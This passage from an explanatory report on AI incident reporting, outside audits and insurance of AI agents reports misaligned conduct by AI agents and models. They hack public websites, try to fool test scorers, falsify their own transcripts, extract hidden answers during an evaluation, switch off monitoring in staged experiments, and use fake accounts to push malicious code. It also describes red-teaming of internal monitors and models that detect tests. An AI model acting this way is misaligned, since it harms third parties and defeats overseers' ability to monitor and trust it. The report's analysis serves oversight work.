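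Outsiders had a better chance in the Australian case. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), the research laboratory Transluce and its partners examined public records from a service that opens web addresses and checks them for threats. AI agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The records showed three attempts to hack public data providers in May and June, including one on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues linked that attempt to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own.

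Someone watching those records could therefore have warned the Australian government in June that agents were attacking a health-statistics site, but would probably not have discovered the Medicare breach. None of the recorded attempts seems to have succeeded, and Cable and colleagues caution that private scans and other routes would not appear in the records.

Once people knew what to look for, the search went quickly. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security connected OpenAI's agents to 55 websites within days of starting work, although it found signs that the agents had tried to erase some records. By the end of September, Transluce's team had also searched a Portuguese web archive. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues,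 2026), the team reported failed hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national archives. But Asymmetric began only after news of the Australian breach, and before September few outsiders had any reason to read through old website scans.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require, or soon will require, developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to a public authority.

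| Rules | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred | A state office |
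| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

The EU code gives a developer two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer can add to the report later. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

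All of these time limits start only when the developer knows about the incident. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit running from 12 August would have saved 14 of the 83 days, and a 72-hour limit would have saved 26. Anthropic told the police within nine days of its discovery, so a 15-day limit would have made no difference and a 72-hour limit would have saved six of the 81 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 and 72 days before the developers noticed.

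The two incidents also probably would not have triggered the American laws. SB 53's clause on loss of control requires death or bodily injury, New York's law follows California's definitions closely, and nobody was hurt in either incident. The EU's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering the Medicare case, but lawyers could dispute whether the breach was serious enough and whether the rule applies to an attack on an Australian server by a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

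These duties also require reports to governments rather than to victims. If OpenAI had filed a report with California on 15 August, a state official would still have had to decide to call the Australian government.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Public databases collect incidents whether or not a law requires anyone to report them. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on press coverage that people submit. Its editors group reports of the same event into one entry and record who allegedly built the system, who used it and who suffered harm. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles, and the AI Vulnerability Database lists flaws.

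These collections are useful for learning what can go wrong and how, but a rising number of entries does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many chances there were for something to go wrong. If chatbot incidents double in a year while conversations quadruple, the rate per conversation has halved. Only the companies know how many conversations there were. An insurer's claims files are better in this one respect, because the insurer knows how many policies it has sold.

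Even a company with complete records has to choose which total to use when calculating how often incidents occur. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic found three break-ins after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. A later scan found four cases in which its models had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* gives the size of that scan, which makes the rate about one case in 120 million. The second rate is some 2,500 times lower, presumably because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would think the danger much smaller than a reader who saw only the first.

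Press coverage also distorts incident counts. A false murder tip from a famous company's model makes national news even though a spam filter caught it, while a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants may never come to a journalist's attention or enter a database.

Editors also have to decide what counts as a single incident. An editor could record the activity of OpenAI's agents as one incident by counting the testing programme behind them, four by counting the Australian systems that OpenAI named, or 55 by counting the websites on Asymmetric's list. Duplicates are hard to remove when sources describe the same event differently. When the Australian prime minister announced the government breaches on the day that Transluce published, even Cable and colleagues could say only that the two accounts were "likely overlapping".

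### When to publish, and how much

The best evidence for early publication is that one company's disclosure can lead another to check its own records. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face was enough, without a warning from a coordination centre, to prompt Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs, which uncovered three break-ins that Anthropic had not known about.

In that review, however, Anthropic looked only for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. The false police tip came from a test that was supposed to use live websites, so such a search would probably have missed it. When a company publishes one kind of failure, other companies tend to look for the same kind.

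Publishing too early can help attackers. If OpenAI had publicly described the Medicare vulnerability on 12 August, anyone could have exploited it before it was fixed. That is a reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling Services Australia privately. The police tip needed even less secrecy because people already knew how to submit a web form.

The choice is harder when a flaw affects many companies' models. All of them need time to make repairs, yet each company that receives an advance warning might leak it. With 30 recipients and a 2 per cent chance that each one leaks, the chance of at least one leak is

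1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

A coordinator should therefore expect a widely shared secret to leak quickly, and should first tell the companies that can do most about the flaw. Developers of models with downloadable weights cannot repair the copies that people already have, so a rule against publishing details of a flaw until every copy is safe would amount to a permanent ban.

Companies also hold back details to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's bounty rewards people who report outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, but an investigator may need that reasoning to work out why an agent attacked a website. Anthropic was more open after one of its own incidents and published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis. When its staff edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. Outsiders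 can try their own edits and see whether they get the same result.

Reports under California's SB 53 are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a developer can tell the authorities more than it would tell its rivals, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year. That summary may be enough for legislators, and a victim such as the Philadelphia police mostly needs to know when the form arrived and what it contained. Engineers at other developers need more detail. If a forged note fools several companies' models, those engineers can hardly test their own models without seeing its text.

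## What can outside evaluators and auditors establish about an AI company?

An outsider can assess how well an AI company manages risks by testing its model, checking whether its claims are true, or judging whether its safeguards are good enough. People often call all three auditing, but each needs different evidence, and a company can pass one and fail another.

Suppose the refund agent's developer claims that the agent rejects 99 per cent of forged supervisor's notes. An evaluator can test the agent by sending it forged notes and counting how many it accepts. An auditor checking the claim needs the developer's records, which should show who ran the test, how many notes they used and whether they tested the version now on sale. Judging whether 99 per cent is good enough requires a standard as well as facts. If fraudsters send 1,000 forged notes a month, the agent will pay refunds on about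 ten of them. A bookshop might accept that, but a shop that sells $4,000 laptops probably would not.

### What the assessors do

METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, does all three kinds of work. Its best-known test measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release, but the model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

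| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

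METR also checks companies' arguments. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR reviewed the next edition with much more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

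METR tests safeguards by trying to defeat them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The underlying question, set out in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is whether a developer's agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them.

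Apollo Research, a London organisation, specialises in tests for deception. In experiments published in 2024, its researchers gave models a goal, then let the models discover that their developers wanted something else and had left them able to switch off the monitoring. Some models switched it off. Such an experiment can establish that a model is capable of deception in a staged situation, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

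Commercial security firms also do this work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and help it decide what to change. An adviser who has recommended a fix is not ideally placed to judge later whether it was good enough.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the break-in shows that outsiders can learn a lot in a short time but can also miss a lot. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

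OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, including their raw reasoning. Because each transcript was extremely long, the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation, that the models had broken in to get the answers to the test. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the scorer into passing them. Hiding the answers more carefully to prevent the attack would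 not have removed that motive.

The agents had also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale. An auditor who relies on such transcripts needs evidence that the system under audit could not edit them.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators raised questions about how the company had put the data together, it invited them back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They learned only on that last visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. If the investigation had lasted only two days, they could easily have published that mistake.

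The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation, or its planned fixes. METR could therefore establish much about what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate before the attack or would be afterwards. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions, but admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

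### Four levels of assurance

An outside assessment of an AI company could mean six days spent on one incident or a year spent on the whole firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers the difference. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a finding, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could establish at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

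| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Staff who ignore the policies; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
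| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; lasting concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
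| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. An AAL-1 auditor of the refund agent would send it forged notes, read the developer's policy and mostly believe what the developer's staff said. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the developer's own tests, confirm that the tested model was the one on sale, and ask staff whether they had followed the release rules last time. The auditor would still assume nobody was actively lying. An AAL-3 auditor would watch release decisions as the company made them and could look into anything. AAL-4 is for situations where the auditor must assume the company will cheat if it can, such as checking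 that American and Chinese developers are keeping to an agreement between their governments.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those that have built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They give their cost estimates with "very high uncertainty". Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out audits, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

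The strongest part of the proposal is its warning about *abstraction errors*, in which readers take an auditor's true conclusion about one part of a company as a conclusion about the whole. An audit might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled but not cover an experimental model with fewer safeguards running on the company's own network. Such an audit would not have revealed the model that broke into Hugging Face.

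In practice, assessments don't always fit neatly into one level of the table. METR's investigators studied detailed records of a past incident, a kind of evidence that Brundage and colleagues first list at AAL-2, but they spent only six days on site, less than an AAL-1 audit usually takes, and looked at nothing else in the company. Depth, time and breadth can vary separately, so a reader given only a single number could miss the one that matters most to them.

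### How developers see it

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three jobs that outside assessors do for a developer. They confirm the developer's tests, test its safety claims with different methods, and supply expertise it lacks. Supplying expertise is closer to contract work than to an independent check.

According to the Forum, assessors who rerun a developer's test often find coding mistakes or discover that rewording a question slightly changes the result. Assessors who review a test's design can ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. The Forum adds that such checks fall short because an exact repeat may require secret techniques or equipment that the developer cannot safely share, and the model may answer differently the second time anyway.

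The main disagreement is over who decides what to examine. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A good argument for this is that the developer knows when a model is nearly finished, and testing an early version may waste everyone's time. But the same discretion lets a company leave out whatever it doesn't want to show. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, widen the scope when they find something odd, and draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

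The Forum also suggests that a narrow check may be enough for models that are far from a dangerous level of capability. This works only if the developer has judged that distance correctly. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold concerned that kind of judgement, and METR needed extensive private data to form them.

### Access, time and staff

Most outside access to frontier companies depends on contracts that the companies can decline to sign or renew. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on private information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for trade secrets, and says it changed no conclusions. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

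The terms can differ greatly even between two reviews of the same document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic could also redact private information from METR's review of automated research, published sixteen days later, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The point about authority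 is hard to dispute, but an evaluator that cannot compel a company to act can still be useful, because preparing for its questions may lead the company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of 141,000 test runs had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in in them.

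A more basic weakness of testing models just before release is that it misses models nobody plans to release, which were involved in some of the worst incidents. OpenAI reports that an internal research prototype was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, and the model that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was also for internal use only.

Outside evaluators have begun to examine AI companies' internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the work included access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Tests of public products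 could not have supported that conclusion. But METR had access because the four companies agreed to give it, and the findings would not have covered a company that declined.

Few people are qualified for this work, as the Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025, and money alone may not solve the problem quickly. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At the rough prices above, that would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits, if there were enough people to carry them out. Each assessor with deep access also adds to the risk that secrets will leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

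Outside tests can also do harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. All four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records came from tests that one outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. Evaluators who run realistic tests need some of the same containment measures as developers.

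### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators can learn less about a model's ordinary behaviour from a test if the model suspects it is being tested. During its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment.

Such reasoning does not prove that a model behaves better because of its suspicion, but it does make good results harder to interpret. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 5 per cent of runs when it had no suspicion of a test, and never when it had one. If it is suspicious in 90 per cent of test runs, the evaluator will observe misbehaviour in only

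0.10 × 5% = 0.5%

of them, one tenth of the rate among unsuspecting runs. This is an extreme case, because it assumes that suspicion always prevents misbehaviour. If the model is equally suspicious during ordinary work, the test result could still be a fair guide to its conduct there. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real use, and only the developer is likely to have those records.

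A model can also behave worse if it suspects that it is in a simulation, because it has less reason to avoid harming targets it believes are imaginary. In the four break-ins, Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic and the UK institute studied the Mythos 5 incident separately and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The cause matters because good behaviour is more likely to continue after release if it comes from training than if it comes from recognising a test.

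In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found no case of a model starting sabotage unprompted. When it placed models partway through sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. The institute said that models' growing awareness of being tested limits what such results can show, so even Opus 4.7's result is not conclusive.

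METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating mildly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could detect misbehaviour and that OpenAI was willing to report it. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that training had taught the model to hide them. Testing the finished model cannot show an evaluator whether it has fewer faults or hides them better, so the evaluator also needs to see how the developer trained the model and what the developer's monitors recorded.

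### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal by talking to a company's staff, but a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely staff can answer. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

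The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that the company told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, without explaining further, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

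The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that invites evaluators in still needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and someone whose job is to talk to METR could break those rules. Or OpenAI may have punished candour and called it a breach of confidentiality. In its report on the break-in, published about six weeks before the news of the dismissals, METR praised OpenAI for being very forthcoming. That suggests OpenAI cooperated well on that investigation, but it is not evidence about what happened to the three researchers.

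The dispute may affect future assessments regardless of who is right. The researchers feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement inside the company. An engineer who does not know which remarks to an evaluator could get them fired is safest saying little. That would particularly damage an AAL-2 audit, because the auditor uses interviews to find out whether staff follow the written policies. Clear written rules on what staff may share, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would help both sides.

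### Reading a clean report

Suppose an evaluator sends the refund agent 300 forged notes and it rejects every one. The agent might still pay one forged note in a hundred, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 300 trials with probability

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but only for notes like those tested, and fraudsters will look for other kinds.

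A clean result needs equally careful wording. Brundage and colleagues give an example conclusion for a three-week AAL-1 audit that includes the statement "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A reader can conclude that competent people tried standard methods on a particular version for three weeks and did not get such help from it. The reader still can't tell whether a more skilled attacker would succeed, whether the company has a more dangerous model in-house, or whether anyone misled the auditors. An AAL-2 report would justify more confidence that the company follows its own procedures, at least in the areas the auditors sampled.

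How long a finding stays valid depends on what it is about. METR's finding that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face describes a past event, so later software updates don't affect it. Findings about how a company makes decisions might hold for six months or a year, and Brundage and colleagues suggest reassessing them about that often. Findings about a model's behaviour can become misleading within days or weeks. METR published its review of automated research at Anthropic on 5 November, but its conclusion that the risk was low applied to the models as of 15 July. By the time the review was published, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

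Even the documents under review can change quickly. METR (2026) had to review two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list the conditions its conclusions depend on, and the conclusions to lapse automatically if any of them fails. If an auditor clears the refund agent in March and the retailer starts letting it send emails in April, the clearance should lapse that day, even if the certificate has eleven months left.

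## How does an insurer judge, price and reduce a risk?

An insurer promises to pay for certain losses in return for a fee, the *premium*. It first *underwrites* the risk, which means deciding whether to cover it, on what conditions and at what price. If the refund agent's certificate goes out of date, the auditor may lose some reputation, but an insurer that relied on the certificate may have to pay for a theft. Insurers therefore have a direct financial reason to find out how risky a customer is, and sometimes to make the customer safer.

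### Application and assessment

Suppose the retailer has let its refund agent look up customers' records and send emails. An attacker could write to the agent and try to get it to send out the whole customer database. The owner thinks such a leak would cost $5 million and applies for a policy.

The application usually starts with a questionnaire. The underwriter might ask what the agent can do, which model it runs on, and whether a person approves large transfers of data. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why such answers have served insurers rather badly in cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. A company may truthfully say that it requires more than a password to log in, but have forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts.

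Checking every answer is expensive. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe a cheaper method in a version of *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) condensed for the Cato Institute. The insurer accepts the answers, then investigates only the customers who make a claim. If a customer's false answer affected the insurer's decision, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. With 100 policyholders, each with a 2 per cent chance of a claim, it investigates about two a year. This discourages lying, but does little to prevent honest mistakes by owners who misunderstand their own software.

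The underwriter can also test the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the expected loss as severity × probability × usage. For severity, the insurer can look at what ordinary data breaches cost, then have a red team test how much damage an attacker could make the agent do. If the red team can never extract more than one customer's record, a severity estimate of $5 million is far too high. For probability, the insurer can run the agent through simulated work and count its failures as a substitute for accident records.

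Suppose the tests suggest that one serious attempt in 1,000 would succeed, and the insurer expects 20 such attempts a year. The expected loss is then

$5,000,000 × 0.001 × 20 = $100,000

which amounts to a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing $5 million. The weakest of the three numbers is the 20 attempts, because no test of the agent can show how many attackers will try. If the trick became popular and the number rose to 200, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 18 per cent.

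Testing each system matters because two companies can use the same model in very different ways. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, simulated a portfolio of AI agents and compared two ways of pricing its insurance. When the insurer looked only at which product a customer used, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. An insurer that priced this way would risk *adverse selection*, in which safer customers leave and the average loss among those who remain rises. The dollar figures are only illustrative, since Xu and colleagues had to derive losses from rules because no body of settled claims for AI agents exists yet.

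### The premium

The insurer can't sell the policy for $100,000, because it also has to pay staff and brokers and reward investors for the capital it holds. If 35 per cent of the premium goes on these, the premium must be

$100,000 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ $154,000

Adding 35 per cent to the expected loss would give $135,000, which would leave only about $88,000 for claims after costs.

The retailer would pay about 3.1 per cent of the policy's *limit*, the most the insurer will pay out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit for cyber policies and 0.3 to 3 per cent for policies that cover mistakes by technology companies. So a 2 per cent chance of losing the full limit would make the refund agent an unusually bad risk.

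Capital matters because the insurer may collect $154,000 in January and owe $5 million in February. Xu and colleagues include a separate charge for this:

premium = (1 + θ) × E(L) + λ × CVaR95(L)

E(L) is the expected loss, θ is a mark-up on it, CVaR95(L) is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years, and λ is the charge for each dollar of that average. For the retailer, the worst 5 per cent of years consist of the 2 per cent with a $5 million leak and another 3 per cent with no leak, so their average loss is $2 million. With θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.017, the premium is again $154,000.

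If a shop's agent instead wrongly pays out $100,000 in small refunds every year, the expected loss is the same but doesn't vary from year to year, and the formula gives a premium of about $122,000. The shop would be foolish to buy this policy, because it would pay about $122,000 to get $100,000 back.

This is one reason for a *deductible*, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. The survey *Insurance and Insurance Markets* (2017) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1963 result that the best policy pays for everything above a deductible, provided that the premium includes a fixed percentage for costs and the insurer knows as much about the risk as the customer does. The customer bears the small losses, which it can afford, and saves the mark-up on them.

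Many policies also include *coinsurance*, under which the customer pays a fixed share of each claim. Suppose the retailer chooses a $100,000 deductible, a $3 million cap and 10 per cent coinsurance. After a $5 million leak, the loss above the deductible is $4.9 million, which the cap reduces to $3 million. The insurer pays 90 per cent of that, or $2.7 million. The expected claim falls to $54,000 and the premium to about $83,000, but the retailer now needs $2.3 million of its own to survive such a leak.

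### Conditions, monitoring and the claim

An insurer can offer a discount to customers who use safeguards. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25 per cent for good security in cyber insurance, and argue that AI insurers should examine closely how well each safeguard works. For example, some defences against hidden instructions try to recognise suspicious text, which a creative attacker can disguise. Others separate the user's commands from the data the agent reads, such as emails, so that nothing in that data can change what the agent does.

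If the stronger defence cut the yearly chance of a leak to 1 per cent, the premium for full cover would fall from $154,000 to $77,000. A retailer that could install the defence for $50,000 a year would do so, but one that had to pay $100,000 would not. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare such premiums to a tax on risk. A regulator has to decide whether everyone must install the defence, whereas an insurer can set a price and let each customer decide whether it is worth installing. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who responded to higher premiums with measures such as new roofs.

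The insurer can also refuse cover unless the retailer takes certain precautions, such as having a person approve large exports of data. Xu and colleagues suggest intervening whenever doing so would reduce expected claims by more than it costs. If an export has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 million loss, a check that prevents the loss saves $5 on average, so the insurer should want it if it costs $4. When they applied such controls to 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases fell by 72 per cent, though they again modelled the losses. An accurate premium alone would have moved those losses to the insurer without preventing any.

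After selling the policy, the insurer needs to know whether the agent has changed. Trout and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests every few months and auditing the whole system once a year. Customers would get time to fix any faults, and those who didn't fix them would pay more or lose their cover. Later, cloud companies and model developers could supply data on which model a customer uses, whether its filters are on, and whether an agent meant for customer support has started giving financial advice.

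Thorough checking may cost more than a small policy can support. Only $54,000 of the retailer's $154,000 is available for costs other than claims, but four quarterly tests at $20,000 each would cost $80,000. Unless insurers can automate most of the testing, they will probably reserve thorough checking for large customers.

If the leak happens anyway, a customer with cyber insurance calls a hotline, and the insurer sends lawyers, investigators and publicists at prices it has already agreed. When an AI agent caused the leak, the customer also needs someone who can isolate the agent or restore an earlier version before it emails more data.

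A claims adjuster then has to work out what went wrong and whether the policy covers it. If the policy excludes losses caused by faults in the underlying model, the adjuster may have to send the attacker's email to the bare model and see how it responds. If the bare model doesn't follow the hidden instruction, the fault probably lies in what the retailer built around it. The adjuster needs records of what the agent read and did, because without them there is little evidence beyond the retailer's account.

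When the policy comes up for renewal, the insurer can raise the price, add conditions or decline to continue. It also has to decide how much one leak should change its estimate of the risk.

### Learning from few losses

A single year's record, with or without a leak, is weak evidence about the chance of a leak next year. Insurers measure experience in policy-years, and one policy in force for one year is one policy-year. Suppose an insurer has 300 policy-years with retail agents and no leaks. The 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate of leaks is then about 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for the evaluator's 300 forged notes. On a $5 million policy, the expected loss could be anything from almost nothing to $50,000 a year. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 policy-years without a leak, or 30 years for an insurer with 100 such customers.

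Insurers rarely rely on their own claims alone. They combine them with a prior estimate, which might come from similar risks or from tests of the agent, and give the claims a weight known as *credibility*:

Z = n / (n + k)

estimate = Z × (rate in the claims data) + (1 − Z) × (prior estimate)

Here n is the number of policy-years, and k is the number needed for the claims data to receive half the weight. Insurers should use a high k when yearly results are mostly luck, and a low k when customers differ greatly and the difference shows in their claims.

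Suppose k = 700 and the prior estimate is 2 per cent a year. With 300 clean policy-years, Z is 0.3 and the new estimate is 1.4 per cent. The premium for full cover falls from $154,000 to about $108,000.

Suppose that the developer released a new model partway through, and only 60 of the 300 policy-years involved the version in use today. If the insurer counts only those 60, Z drops to about 0.08, the estimate goes back up to 1.84 per cent, and the premium is about $142,000. Discarding the older data may be too strict, because the new model probably shares some weaknesses with the old one. The insurer could count each older policy-year as half or a quarter of a year, but it would be guessing at the right fraction.

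Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, claims from a year ago involve agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can. Data on the cost of claims should stay useful longer than data on their frequency, because notifying a million customers of a leak costs about the same whichever model caused it.

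Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the public mostly learns of AI harms that companies cannot hide, so the known cases are few and unrepresentative. Past claims can also be a poor guide to future losses because attackers change their methods. Cyber insurers had years of claims data by 2019, yet a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised them and led to large premium increases.

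In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that every new risk lacks loss data, and that insurers can test AI systems far more cheaply than they could have tested a nuclear power station. This is a good answer where the tests resemble real use, but a weaker one where models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, or where attackers try something the testers did not.

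### Losses that arrive together

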